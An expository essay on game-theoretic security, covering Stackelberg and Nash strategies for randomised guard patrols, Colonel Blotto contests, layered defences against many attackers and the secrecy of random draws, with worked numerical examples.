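If neither side can see the other's odds, game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing alone. In this game the defender guards the first site one third of the time, the attacker hits the first site one third of the time, and the expected loss is 2. If the defender instead openly commits to guarding the first site slightly more than one third of the time, the attacker sees these odds and goes for the landmark. The defender would rather be attacked there, so the expected loss falls to about 1.

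Committing to a fixed post would be worse than not committing, because even the better post leaves a loss of 3. Kiekintveld and colleagues make the same point with rock, paper, scissors, where a player who must announce a fixed move is certain to lose.

A fixed commitment can help in other games. An and Tambe give this example in *Stackelberg Security Games (SSG)*, with the leader's payoff first in each cell.

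| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a | 3, 1 | 5, 0 |
| Leader plays b | 2, 0 | 4, 2 |

When both players move at once, the leader plays a, which gives it a higher payoff than b whatever the follower does. The follower responds with c, and the leader gets 3. If the leader commits to b, the follower switches to d and the leader gets 4. If the leader commits to playing a and b with equal probability, the follower still plays d, and the leader's average payoff rises to 4.5. Raising the probability of a to just under two thirds increases that average to nearly 4.67. If the probability goes above two thirds, the follower switches back to c.

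Von Stengel and Zamir (2010) showed in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* that a leader who commits to a mixed strategy never does worse than in simultaneous play. The leader can always commit to its Nash equilibrium strategy, which under the usual rule for ties gives it at least its equilibrium payoff. In a zero-sum game, the defender also gains nothing by committing first, because by the minimax theorem its expected loss is v either way.

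The rule for ties seems generous to the defender. If the guard is at the first site exactly one third of the time, the publicity-seeker expects 2 from either site, while the defender expects to lose 4 from an attack on the first and 1 from an attack on the second. The rule assumes the attacker chooses the second, so the defender's expected loss is 1. The usual justification, which *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (2025) repeats for defence against drones, is that the defender can break the tie by slightly reducing coverage of the target it wants attacked, which barely changes its expected loss. If the attacker instead broke ties against the defender, a best strategy might not exist, because the defender would want to get as close as possible to one third without reaching it.

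In *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (2004), von Stengel and Zamir showed that for nearly all payoff tables, how the follower breaks ties does not affect the payoff that a leader can approach. But in *Pure or Unstable* (2026), Bulinski, White and Nguyen proved that if both sides' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the best commitment is either a pure strategy or a mixed strategy at which the follower has an equally good reply that hurts the leader. This problem never arises in zero-sum games, because replies that are equally good for the follower are equally bad for the leader.

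The theorem does not strictly cover security games, because many of their payoffs are equal by design rather than random. The two-site game has the same weakness, though. If the defender guards the first site just over a third of the time, an attacker who slightly misjudges that probability may hit the first site, raising the expected loss from 1 to 4. A cautious defender could guard the first site 40 per cent of the time. The landmark would then be worth 2.4 to the attacker and the first site only 1.8. This margin for error would raise the expected loss from 1 to 1.2.

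### Two guards and four targets

For small games of this kind, the defender can find the best probabilities for its random choice by solving one linear program per target. Each program finds the probabilities that are best for the defender among those that make a particular target the attacker's best response. The defender then uses the best of these solutions. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published this method in 2006.

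Kiekintveld and colleagues found a much faster method for identical guards who can go anywhere. It starts with no coverage at all and lowers the attacker's best payoff step by step, always keeping the most attractive targets equally attractive. Guarding a target that the attacker would not hit anyway is a waste, so the method adds a target only when the others have become no better than it is. If a target is worth u to the attacker without a guard and g with one, then holding its expected value down to x takes coverage of

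c = (u − x) / (u − g).

Suppose a defender has two guards and four targets worth 10, 8, 5 and 2. The game is zero-sum, and a guard stops an attack completely, so g is zero and the formula becomes c = 1 − x/u. With no guards, the attacker attacks the first target and gains 10. Coverage of 0.2 on that target lowers its expected value to 8, level with the second. To lower both to 5, the value of the third, the defender needs coverage of 0.5 on the first and 0.375 on the second. This uses 0.875 of one guard, leaving 1.125 guards for further coverage.

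The next step would be to bring all three down to 2, the value of the fourth target. That would take a total coverage of 2.15, which is more than the defender has. It therefore spreads what is left over the first three targets so that they stay equal. The coverage probabilities must add up to 2, so

3 − x(1/10 + 1/8 + 1/5) = 2,

which gives x = 1/0.425, or about 2.35.

| Attacker's best expected payoff | Target worth 10 | Target worth 8 | Target worth 5 | Target worth 2 | Guards needed |
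|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 | 0.875 |
| 2.35 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 (out of reach) | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0 | 2.15 |

An attack on any of the first three targets causes an expected loss of 2.35. The fourth target never has a guard, but an attack there causes a loss of only 2. The best fixed plan, guarding the two most valuable targets every day, leads to a loss of 5 because the attacker hits the third.

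Randomising without calculating the odds can waste the whole advantage of randomising. If the defender guards every target half the time, the attacker hits the most valuable one for an expected loss of 5, which is no better than the fixed plan. Coverage in proportion to value (0.8, 0.64, 0.4 and 0.16) is better, but the attacker can still cause an expected loss of 3 by hitting the third target. Ordóñez, Tambe and colleagues warn against such weightings in *Deployed Security Games for Patrol Planning* because they leave out how an intelligent attacker will respond.

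No choice of odds lets the defender guarantee an expected loss below 2.35. The attacker can strike the three richest targets with probabilities of about 0.24, 0.29 and 0.47, which are inversely proportional to their values. Two guards must leave at least one of the three open, and the expected loss is then at least 2.35, whichever target it is.

The method also stops when some target has a guard all the time. Suppose attackers can often get past the guard at the first and richest target, so hitting it is worth 4 on average even with a guard there. The defender can hold the attacker to 4 by guarding the first target all the time, the second target half the time and the third one fifth of the time. That uses 1.7 guards. The remaining 0.3 can't lower the attacker's best payoff, because the first target will still be worth 4 unless its guard gets better.

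Working with coverage probabilities takes far less computation than working with lists of arrangements. In Kiekintveld and colleagues' tests on random games with 20 targets and five guards, the fastest general method then available took nearly five minutes on average, while a program based on coverage probabilities took 0.002 seconds. In a single trial on a 2009 computer, the step-by-step method solved a game with a million targets and 10,000 guards in about an hour and a half.

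### From probabilities to a roster

To turn coverage probabilities into a daily assignment, the defender has to draw a complete arrangement of guards rather than draw separately for each target. With probabilities of 0.76, 0.71 and 0.53, separate draws would select all three targets on 29 per cent of days, and there are only two guards.

In the example, the exact coverage probabilities are 13/17, 12/17 and 9/17. The two guards always cover two of the three richest targets, so the target worth 10 is open only when they cover the other two. They must therefore cover that pair with probability 4/17. The same reasoning gives the probabilities for the other two pairs.

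| Guards at the targets worth | Probability |
|---|---|
| 10 and 8 | 8/17 |
| 10 and 5 | 5/17 |
| 8 and 5 | 4/17 |

The defender can make such a draw for any number of identical guards by laying the targets' probabilities end to end as strips. Here the strips have lengths 13/17, 12/17 and 9/17, so they cover a line from 0 to 2. The defender picks a random number between 0 and 1, then sends one guard to the target whose strip contains that number and the other to the target whose strip contains the number plus 1. No strip is longer than 1, so the guards never end up at the same target. Each target gets a guard with a probability equal to the length of its strip.

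Guards are often not interchangeable. If the second guard lacks clearance for the richest target, for example, the defender needs a table of how often each guard should be at each target, with guards as rows and targets as columns.

| | Target worth 10 | Target worth 8 | Target worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First guard | 13/17 | 4/17 | 0 |
| Second guard | 0 | 8/17 | 9/17 |

Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2010), in *Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games*, turn such tables into rosters with the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem. If no row or column adds up to more than 1, the table is a weighted average of actual assignments, in which each guard has at most one target and each target at most one guard. Here the assignments are the same three pairs as before, with the same probabilities, and the first guard always takes the richer target of the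 pair. The missing clearance therefore leaves the defender no worse off in this case.

The defender also doesn't need a long list of arrangements. Xu uses a general result that, with n targets, a mixture of at most n + 1 arrangements can produce any feasible set of coverage probabilities. With ten guards and a hundred sites, the defender needs at most 101 of the about 17 trillion possible arrangements.

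A computer should make the random draw, because, as Ordóñez and colleagues point out, people are bad at acting randomly and easily fall into patterns. Overruling the computer can also raise the expected loss. Suppose a supervisor in the four-target example dislikes leaving the target worth 8 open and redraws whenever that happens. The defender then never covers the targets worth 10 and 5 together, and the other two pairs come up two thirds and one third of the time. The expected loss from an attack on either of those two targets rises to 3.33. The software that Ordóñez and colleagues built for the Los Angeles airport police lets users force or forbid a checkpoint at a particular time, but warns them when their instructions make a checkpoint unreasonably unlikely somewhere.

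### Does it matter whether anyone is watching?

A defender often cannot tell whether the attacker has been watching, because some attackers don't bother and some measures, such as undercover officers, are hard to observe. If the attacker knows the defender's odds, the defender wants its Stackelberg strategy. If both sides choose without seeing the other's odds, a Nash strategy is the natural choice. The two strategies can conflict. In An and Tambe's table, for example, the leader should play b at least some of the time if the follower is watching, but never if it isn't.

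Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, proved that this conflict disappears in a large class of security games. In these games, the attacker hits only one target, and any guard who can cover a group of targets on one patrol can also cover any part of that group. Every Stackelberg strategy of the defender is then also a Nash strategy. If there are several Nash equilibria, the defender can't pick the wrong one, because any equilibrium strategy of one side forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other.

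The proof links both kinds of strategy to minimax strategies, which hold the attacker's best payoff as low as possible. In every security game with a single attack, the minimax strategies are exactly the defender's Nash strategies. Replacing the defender's payoffs with the negative of the attacker's makes the game zero-sum. This may change how much a guard at each target is worth to the defender, but a change in the attacker's probabilities can compensate. For example, if a guard at one target becomes worth twice as much, halving the chance of an attack there keeps the guard's expected value the same. The defender therefore has the same equilibrium strategies in both games, and in the zero-sum game these are the minimax strategies.

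The Stackelberg strategy must also hold the attacker to the minimum payoff. If it didn't, the defender could start from a strategy that does and remove a little coverage from the targets the attacker liked best under the supposed Stackelberg strategy. Those targets would again be the attacker's favourites, but they would have more coverage than they had there, so the defender would be better off. This argument requires that the defender can remove coverage from one target without changing the others, which the condition on patrols guarantees.

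In a zero-sum game, minimising the attacker's best payoff also minimises the defender's worst loss, so the minimax, Nash and Stackelberg strategies coincide. *A Unified Framework for Joint Sensor Placement and Scheduling for Intrusion Detection* (2026), for example, uses this result to model the defender and intruder as choosing at the same time, noting that the Nash and Stackelberg equilibria coincide in its class of games. Many practical problems are close to zero-sum. In Xu's example of ticket inspections on a metro, any fine the evader pays goes to the operator, and any fare the evader avoids is the operator's loss.

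When the two sides want different things, the strategy that limits the attacker's payoff differs from the one that caps the defender's loss. Against the publicity-seeker, the defender guards the first site one third of the time under both the Stackelberg and Nash strategies, but two thirds of the time under the strategy that caps its loss at 2. The defender therefore still needs to know what the attacker wants, even though Korzhyk and colleagues' theorem removes the need to know whether the attacker is watching.

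The condition on patrols can fail when each patrol covers a fixed group of targets. In a counterexample from the same paper, one guard can take patrol A, which covers targets 1 and 2, or patrol B, which covers targets 3 and 4.

| | Defender, guard present / absent | Attacker, guard present / absent |
|---|---|---|
| Target 1 (patrol A) | 10 / 9 | 2 / 5 |
| Target 2 (patrol A) | −2 / −3 | 3 / 4 |
| Target 3 (patrol B) | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
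| Target 4 (patrol B) | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 |

The defender would much rather have the attacker hit target 1 than target 2. If the guard takes patrol A with probability x, an attack on target 1 is worth 5 − 3x to the attacker and an attack on target 2 is worth 4 − x, so the attacker prefers target 1 as long as x is below one half. A defender whose odds are visible therefore takes patrol A half the time and patrol B the other half, even though patrol B covers targets that nobody would attack. The defender's expected payoff is 9.5. If the attacker cannot see the odds, time on patrol B does not affect the attacker's choice, so the guard should always take patrol A. The attacker then hits target 2, and the defender gets −2.

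If the guard could also cover target 2 alone, the conflict would disappear. The defender would cover target 2 all the time and target 1 two thirds of the time. Both targets would then be worth 3 to the attacker, the lowest its best payoff can go. If the attacker broke the tie in the defender's favour, the defender would get about 9.67, more than before.

Checkpoints and dog patrols at an airport meet the condition because each unit covers one place at a time. Air marshals, the armed officers on passenger flights, don't meet it because a marshal who flies out also has to fly back. In principle, a marshal could travel as an ordinary passenger on one leg, but would have to commit to not intervening in a hijacking on that leg, and the attacker would have to believe that commitment.

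Such conflicts seem to be rare. Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with ten targets for each of many combinations of guards and patrols. When each patrol covered a fixed group of two or three targets, the Stackelberg strategy was not a Nash strategy in fewer than 6 per cent of games, and this share fell to zero as the number of possible patrols grew. The share was much higher when the attacker could hit several targets at once.

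### Linked patrols and many kinds of attacker

Patrols that cover several targets also make the probabilities harder to compute. If one guard can patrol either targets 1 and 2 or targets 2 and 3, covering targets 1 and 3 half the time each means covering target 2 all the time. A program can handle this restriction by choosing a probability for each patrol and adding up the coverage. But sometimes the resulting probabilities look feasible even though no roster can produce them.

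Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr give an example with six targets and three identical guards. The targets fall into two groups of three, and a guard can cover any two targets in the same group. If the defender guards each of the six possible pairs with probability one half, the probabilities add up to three, which matches the number of guards. Every target belongs to two pairs, so its coverage appears to be 100 per cent. But three guards can cover at most five targets at once, because covering one group completely takes two guards and the third can cover only two targets in the other group. The highest coverage the defender can give all targets equally is therefore 5/6, so an attacker would get through one time in six.

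Whether a computer can find the best odds quickly depends on the patrols and the guards. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr worked out the main cases. In the table, "quick" means that the computing time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. "Hard" means NP-hard, so no known method is quick in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

| Each patrol covers | Identical guards | Different guards |
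|---|---|---|
| One target | Quick | Quick |
| An outbound and a return flight | Quick | Hard |
| Any two targets | Quick | Hard |
| Three or more targets | Hard | Hard |

The hard cases stay hard even if the game is zero-sum. The proof for patrols of three targets can be illustrated with 300 targets and 100 guards. Each possible patrol covers three particular targets, so the defender can avoid all losses only if 100 of the patrols together cover every target exactly once. Deciding whether such a set exists is a known NP-hard problem, so finding the best way to randomise the patrols must be at least as hard.

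Xu showed that, for any set of feasible arrangements of the defender's resources in a security game, computing a minimax strategy, a Stackelberg strategy or the best Nash equilibrium is as hard as finding the single arrangement that covers the most weight when each target is given a weight. A fast algorithm for this simpler problem gives fast algorithms for all three, and the reverse is also true.

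This result suggests a practical method, column generation, for handling very long lists of arrangements. The computer starts with a few arrangements, solves the game with only those, and then looks for the arrangement that would do best against the attacker's odds in that solution. If that arrangement would improve the defender's result, the computer adds it and solves the game again.

In the four-target example, the computer starts with a single arrangement, guards at the targets worth 10 and 8. The attacker hits the third target, and the loss is 5. The computer then adds a pair that includes the third target, guarding the targets worth 10 and 5. The best mixture of the two pairs has an expected loss of 3.08, with the attacker choosing between the second and third targets. Guards at those two targets would stop every such attack, so the computer adds that pair, and the expected loss falls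 to 2.35. No other pair can improve on this, so the search ends after using three of the six possible pairs. The method avoids far more work in large problems, although with complicated patrols, finding the next arrangement may itself be hard.

Choosing the odds is also harder when there are several types of attacker. An airport may face both a well-funded terrorist group and an amateur acting alone, who value the terminals differently. In the version of the game that Ordóñez and colleagues use, the defender estimates the probability of each type and chooses one set of odds, and each type then plays its own best response. The textbook approach merges the types into a single attacker whose strategy names a target for every type. With eight terminals and ten types, this attacker has 8¹⁰ possible strategies, more than a billion.

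Ordóñez and colleagues keep the types separate instead. Their program has one yes-or-no variable for each pair of type and terminal, recording whether that type attacks there, which makes 80 in this example. The problem is now short to write down, but solving it can still take a very long time. It is NP-hard even for games small enough to write out in full, and Korzhyk and colleagues note that no fast method can guarantee a good approximate answer either, unless all NP-hard problems of this kind turn out to be quick to solve.

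A defender who only wants to cap its own expected loss avoids this difficulty, because it prepares for every target and doesn't need to predict which one each type will choose. Each combination of attacker type and target adds one constraint to a single linear program, so ten types and eight terminals add at most 80.

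## How far can a smaller budget stretch against a larger one?

In most of the security games in the previous section, the attacker could strike only once, and a guard in the right place usually stopped the attack. An attacker with a larger budget can send more people than a guard can handle, attack several sites on the same day, or keep trying until a defence fails.

### The Colonel Blotto game

Émile Borel proposed the oldest model of such a contest in 1921. Two sides each divide a fixed budget of forces among several sites without seeing how the other has divided its own. Whoever sends more to a site wins it, and each side wants to win as many sites as it can. The model is called the Colonel Blotto game, after a fictitious officer in a 1950 RAND memorandum.

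In this game, a defender with a fixed plan can lose every site if an attacker with a larger budget discovers it. For example, if the defender has 99 units of force and the attacker has 100, the attacker can send slightly more than the defender to each site.

A defender who randomises can keep some of the sites even when the attacker's budget is much larger. Brian Roberson worked out how many in 2006, and *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2010) restates the result. Let r be the weaker side's budget as a fraction of the stronger side's, and let n be the number of sites, with n at least three. If r is above 2/n, the weaker side wins a fraction r/2 of the sites on average. A defender with half the attacker's budget can therefore expect to hold a quarter of the sites.

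Suppose the attacker has the larger budget, A, and the defender has a fraction r of that amount to spread across n sites. The attacker sends each site a random amount between 0 and 2A/n, with every amount in that range equally likely. The defender abandons each site with probability 1 − r and otherwise draws an amount in the same way. On average, the defender wins half of the sites it contests, which is r/2 of the total.

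Neither side can improve on this, because each side's strategy makes all sites equally good places for the other to spend. A defender who sends x to a site wins it with probability nx/(2A), so it wins at most nr/2 sites on average, however it divides its budget of rA. An attacker who sends x wins with probability (1 − r) + rnx/(2A), so it wins at most n(1 − r/2) sites on average. Each side's amounts must also add up to its budget every time, so it cannot draw the amount for each site independently. A major part of Roberson's proof shows that suitable joint draws exist.

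When r is below 2/n, the defender's share shrinks faster than its budget. A correction to the original article, Roberson (2010), in *Errata*, gives the share as 2/n − 2/(n²r) for r between 1/(n − 1) and 2/n. At r = 1/n, the attacker can match the defender's entire budget at every site, so the defender wins nothing if ties go to the attacker. With ten sites and a defender's budget of 100, the results are as follows.

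| Attacker's budget | Sites the defender expects to hold |
|---|---|
| 100 | 5 |
| 200 | 2.5 |
| 500 | 1 |
| 750 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 or more | 0 |

More sites help the weaker side here. An attacker with ten times the defender's budget wins every site when there are ten, but with 40 the defender holds two on average, because the attacker can no longer match the defender's whole budget at every site.

Real guards and vehicles come in whole numbers, and nobody has completely solved the whole-number version of the game. Dziubiński (2025), in *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game*, found formulas for many of the unsolved cases, but a gap remains where the weaker side is close to losing everything. For example, if the stronger side has 100 guards for ten sites, the formulas cover a weaker side with up to 10 guards or at least 18, but not 11 to 17. A computer can still solve particular games in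 that gap.

A weak defender does badly in the Blotto game partly because the larger force at a site always wins it. In a version that Friedman published in 1958, each side's chance of winning a site equals its share of the forces there, so the smaller force sometimes wins. Neither side needs to randomise, and both divide their forces in proportion to the value of the sites. The weaker side then wins, on average, r/(1 + r) of the total value, where r is its budget divided by the stronger side's. A defender with a tenth of the attacker's budget wins about 9 per cent instead of nothing.

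The Blotto game also assumes that unspent forces are worthless, so the attacker always spends everything. Roberson and Dmitriy Kvasov studied a version in which each side keeps what it doesn't spend. Suppose there are ten sites, each worth $20 million to either side, and the defender has $50 million. The attacker then does best to spend at most √(10 × 20 × 50 / 2), or about $71 million, even if it has a billion. The defender holds about 35 per cent of the sites, whereas in the original game an attacker with a billion would take them all. This helps only if the attacker cares about saving money, since a government that wants the sites at any price will spend the billion.

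### When one success is enough

In the Blotto game, a poor defender can give up some sites and fight for the rest. The operator of a power grid may not have that option, because losing one station can bring down the whole network. Kovenock and Roberson analyse a contest in which the attacker needs to win only one site and the defender must hold them all. Each side pays for the forces it uses, and the larger force at each site wins it, with ties going to the defender.

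Suppose the grid has ten stations. Keeping it running is worth $100 million to the operator, and bringing it down is worth $2 million to the attacker. In equilibrium, the operator picks one random amount between 0 and $2 million and spends that amount at each station, for an average total of $10 million. The attacker does not attack 80 per cent of the time. Otherwise it picks one station at random and spends a random amount of up to $2 million attacking it. Half of these attacks succeed, so the grid goes down 10 per cent of the time, which costs the operator another $10 million on average.

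The operator is left with $80 million. In general, if a network of n stations is worth w to the defender and a successful attack is worth s to the attacker, the defender keeps w − ns, provided this is not negative. Each extra station costs the operator another $2 million, so with fifty stations the grid would have no net value to it. The operator bears these costs even though the attacker only breaks even on average.

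The operator protects every station and randomises only how much it spends on each. If it left some stations undefended, as the weaker side does in the Blotto game, an attacker could send a token force to every station and be sure to win an undefended one.

### Spending before the attack

Governments usually have to pay for defences such as walls and locks long before an attack, and an attacker can see most of them. Powell (2009), in *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"*, studied a defender who divides its budget among sites before the attacker chooses where to strike. This game always has a simple equilibrium in which neither side randomises, whereas equilibria of the Blotto game are often very complicated. The defender minimises the attacker's best payoff, even though the game need not be zero-sum. If several sites are then equally attractive to the attacker, it strikes the one where the defender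 loses least.

The defender finds the minimax allocation by levelling the damage that remains. In the formulas of Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum (2012), in *Allocating multiple defensive resources in a zero-sum game setting*, an attack on site i does expected damage bᵢ if the defender spends nothing there, and each unit of spending lowers that by aᵢ. The defender should spend

xᵢ = (bᵢ − θ) / aᵢ

at every site where bᵢ is above θ, and nothing elsewhere. It sets θ, the worst remaining damage, at the level that just uses up the budget.

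Suppose four sites would suffer damage of 10, 8, 5 and 2, and each $1 million lowers the damage at a site by 1. With $8 million, the defender should spend $5 million at the first site and $3 million at the second, which leaves a worst case of 5. With $11 million, it should spend $6 million, $4 million and $1 million at the first three sites, which leaves a worst case of 4.

Randomising would not help this defender. Choosing between two spending plans by coin flip gives each site the same expected damage as spending the average of the two planned amounts there, as long as neither plan spends more than is useful. The defender can therefore publish its budget. By contrast, a defender with one guard and two sites needs to randomise because it can't post half a guard at each.

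In the example, moving to the larger budget takes no money away from any site. Golany and colleagues prove that this always holds when the defender has a single kind of resource, so a government can build its defences in stages. With two kinds, it can fail. In their counterexample, a defender has one unit of a resource that works well at both of two sites, and the best place for it is the more valuable site. The defender then acquires two units of another resource, which is nearly as good at the valuable site but almost useless at the other. The defender should now use the new resource at the valuable site and move the old one to the other site. This cuts the worst remaining damage to 0.4, compared with 0.68 if the old resource has to stay. A defender who expects to buy both kinds should therefore be careful about committing the first permanently to one site.

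Some spending protects every site at once. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) extends the allocation problem to a defender who can also pay for border defence, intelligence or counterterrorist operations. Suppose the defender with $11 million spends $3 million of it on border controls. With only $8 million left for the sites, the worst case rises from 4 to 5, but only for attackers who get past the border. The controls are worth buying if they stop more than one attacker in five.

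Border controls become more attractive as the number of sites grows. With forty sites, each facing damage of 10, $11 million spread across them would lower the damage at each by only 0.275. The same $3 million border programme would be worth buying if it stopped even 1 per cent of attackers. But border controls do nothing against an attacker already in the country, and the success rate of an intelligence service is much harder to estimate than the strength of a wall.

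Kovenock and Roberson found a similar advantage in a contest over many sites where only one side can buy equal strength at all the sites together for less than buying it site by site. That side's expected profit exactly equals this saving, and its rival's is zero.

### Several strikes at once

In the previous section's example, with two guards and targets worth 10, 8, 5 and 2, the best random plan leaves an expected loss of 2.35 at each of the three most valuable targets. An attacker who can strike any two of them at once therefore causes an average loss of 4.7.

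The defender can't reduce this expected loss by changing how often each target is guarded. The attacker can strike two of the three most valuable targets, leaving out the one worth 10 with probability 9/17, the one worth 8 with probability 7/17 and the one worth 5 with probability 1/17. Two guards always leave at least one of the three open, and whichever it is, the expected loss is at least 4.7.

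| Targets struck at once | Expected loss, best random plan | Loss, best fixed plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.35 | 5 |
| 2 | 4.71 | 7 |
| 3 | 6.75 | 7 |
| 4 | 7 | 7 |

Randomising prevents less loss as the attacker adds teams, because it works by making the attacker miss the unguarded targets, and an attacker with enough teams to strike every target will always hit them. Adding a guard then helps more than improving the randomisation. With three guards permanently at the three richest targets, the defender would lose only 2 from two simultaneous strikes.

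Successive attacks can produce stranger results if they destroy what they hit, since a destroyed site can't be attacked again. Iqbal, Chappell and Abbott (2026) point out in *Continuation-Adjusted Full-Support Indifference in a Feedback Stackelberg Attacker-Defender Attrition Game* that an attacker who expects to profit from a second raid may prefer a guarded site, because the guard keeps it standing. In their example with three sites and two rounds, if both sides care enough about the second round, the defender should abandon the site that a short-sighted defender would protect most, and leave part of its budget unspent.

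### Fifteen layers and 100,000 attackers

Defenders of computer networks often put several obstacles in a row, such as a firewall, a password check and a virus scanner, so that an intruder has to beat all of them. Security engineers call this defence in depth. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, calculated how well it holds up as the number of attacks grows. If each of n layers fails against a given attempt with probability p, the attempt gets through all of them with probability pⁿ. The chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

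L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ,

which is close to Npⁿ when that number is small. The attacker's effort N multiplies the risk, while the number of layers is an exponent.

Many weak layers can together give strong protection. In one of Lohn's examples, each layer fails 43 per cent of the time, yet ten layers keep the risk from five attempts to about 0.1 per cent. Adding seventeen more layers of the same quality would keep the risk from five million attempts below that level.

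The formula assumes that every attempt is different. But in most large attacks today, a worm or a botnet repeats the same method, and a given target's defences usually stop all of the copies or none. Lohn worries that AI could make each attempt different.

In a second model, attackers can also learn. A layer that an attacker has broken stays broken for that attacker, but each failed attempt has a probability d of being detected, after which the defender repairs everything. An attacker fails (1 − p)/p times on average before breaking each layer, or n(1 − p)/p times across n layers. Lohn takes the chance of getting through undetected to be (1 − d) raised to that total. With 15 layers that each take 20 attempts on average and a 5 per cent detection rate, an attacker fails 285 times and stays undetected with a probability of about one in 2.2 million. The chance that at least one of 100,000 such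 attackers gets through is then under 5 per cent. Doubling the number of layers would lower it to about one in 100 million.

These figures are too optimistic because they are based on an attacker with average luck. If each attempt succeeds with probability 5 per cent, some attackers break a layer on the first or second try, and these are the most likely to escape detection. A success and a detection are about equally likely to come first, so an attacker gets past each layer undetected 51 per cent of the time. The chance of passing all 15 layers undetected is about one in 22,000. Of 100,000 attackers, four or five would succeed on average, and the chance of at least one breach is about 99 per cent.

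Even after the correction, each extra layer roughly halves the number of successful attackers, so 22 layers would bring the risk back under 5 per cent. But doubling the layers from 15 to 30 gives a risk of about one in 5,000, far higher than one in 100 million.

Independence between the layers matters more. Suppose one flaw opens every layer at once, such as an administrator's password that works everywhere or a bug in software that all the layers share. If each attacker has a probability q of finding it, the basic formula becomes

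L = 1 − [(1 − q)(1 − pⁿ)]ᴺ.

Adding layers can't reduce L below 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ, where N is the number of attackers and q is each attacker's chance of finding a flaw that all the layers share. With 100,000 attackers and a q of one in 100,000, that floor is 63 per cent. If q is one in a million, the floor is still nearly 10 per cent. A defender with many layers should therefore spend its next dollar on looking for what the layers have in common.

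Some of Lohn's simplifications disadvantage the defender. For example, a defender who catches one intruder and changes a stolen password also locks out everyone else who had that password, but the model omits this benefit.

### Attackers who change route

Lohn's layers form a single line, but a company's network usually has several ways in. *Security Games with Layered Defenses* (Ling, Černý and colleagues, 2026) models a network with several parallel paths to the same target, each with its own series of obstacles. The attacker can switch paths after any attempt. The defender chooses how long each attempt at each obstacle takes, within a fixed total, because slow password checks also annoy legitimate users. The attacker's reward is 1 for an immediate success and shrinks over time, and the defender chooses the delays that minimise the best attacker's expected reward.

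Switching paths helps the attacker because many obstacles get harder after a failure. In the paper's example, the first attempt on one path succeeds with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.6, while the only attempt allowed on another path succeeds with probability 0.7. An attacker who starts on the first path and switches after a failure has a 94 per cent chance of success within two attempts, compared with 92 per cent for one who stays.

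A computer can find the best attack quickly, even though a network with 100 paths of the kind in the experiments has roughly 15¹⁰⁰ possible states. This is possible because a classic result by the statistician John Gittins gives each path a score that depends only on its own state, and the best attacker always works on the path with the highest score. The computer can then adjust the delays against that attack.

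Ling and colleagues proved that no fixed factor limits how much worse a defence designed for greedy attackers, who always go for whatever looks most promising on the next attempt, can do against an attacker who plans ahead. They also measured the loss in less extreme cases, using randomly generated networks. In one set with eight paths, a defender who planned for a greedy attacker expected to hold the attacker's reward to 0.16, but the best attacker got 0.70. A defence designed for the best attacker would have held it to 0.39.

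Extra paths also helped the attacker, as extra stations did in the power grid. In another set of experiments, the best attacker's reward rose from 0.26 with three paths to 0.57 with eight, because the defender had to spread the same total delay across more paths.

The experiments use only artificial networks with three obstacles on every path. The model also needs the success probability for every attempt at every obstacle, which is very hard to estimate for a real network. Small errors in these probabilities did much less harm in the tests than assuming the wrong kind of attacker.

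### Why a longer key is cheaper than another guard

Encryption gives a weak defender its greatest advantage over a strong attacker. A key of k bits is a string of k zeros and ones, so there are 2ᵏ possible keys. If the defender picks one at random and the attacker can try N of them, the attacker finds the right one with probability N/2ᵏ. Picking the key at random is a minimax strategy, like the guard's lottery in the two-site game, but with vastly more pure strategies to choose from.

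Each extra bit in an encryption key doubles the work of an attacker who has to search for it, while adding almost nothing to the defender's. A machine that tested a billion billion keys a second would need about five trillion years on average to find a 128-bit key. If the attacker bought a million such machines, the defender could offset them by adding 20 bits. A longer key may do nothing to stop an attacker who steals the key from an employee or finds a weakness in the cipher.

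Adding layers of defence gives some of the same exponential advantage as adding bits to a key, but each new layer may cost as much as the last. The defender also can't be sure that the layers don't share a flaw, whereas the bits of a properly generated key are independent because the defender drew them that way.

Guards and patrols lack this advantage. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose which ten of a hundred sites to guard, but the attacker only needs to find one of the 90 unguarded sites. A wrong guess at a key gets the attacker nothing, whereas an attacker who picks a site at random will find it unguarded 90 per cent of the time. An eleventh guard lowers that to 89 per cent.

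## What must stay secret for randomisation to protect?

A defender who randomises can publish the probabilities but must hide the result of each draw. In the two-site game from the first section, the defender loses 6 or 3, depending on the site, if the attacker hits an unguarded one. The guard's random assignment has an expected loss of 2 against an attacker who knows only the probabilities, but 4 against one who also knows where the guard is that day.

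### The system and the key

Cryptographers make the same distinction. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtains the whole system, as long as the key stays secret. The main reason for Kerckhoffs's principle is practical. Many people handle a cipher machine over the years, so the enemy will probably get one. Replacing every machine is slow and expensive, but replacing a key takes minutes.

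The patrol odds don't need to be secret, but the draw for each shift must stay secret until the shift ends. Anyone who watches the two sites for a year can count how often each has a guard, and a defender who kept changing the odds to spoil the count would have to move away from the best ones. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) makes the same distinction in a game about stolen passwords and keys. One of its attackers knows the defender's whole strategy before play starts, "but not the opponent's randomness".

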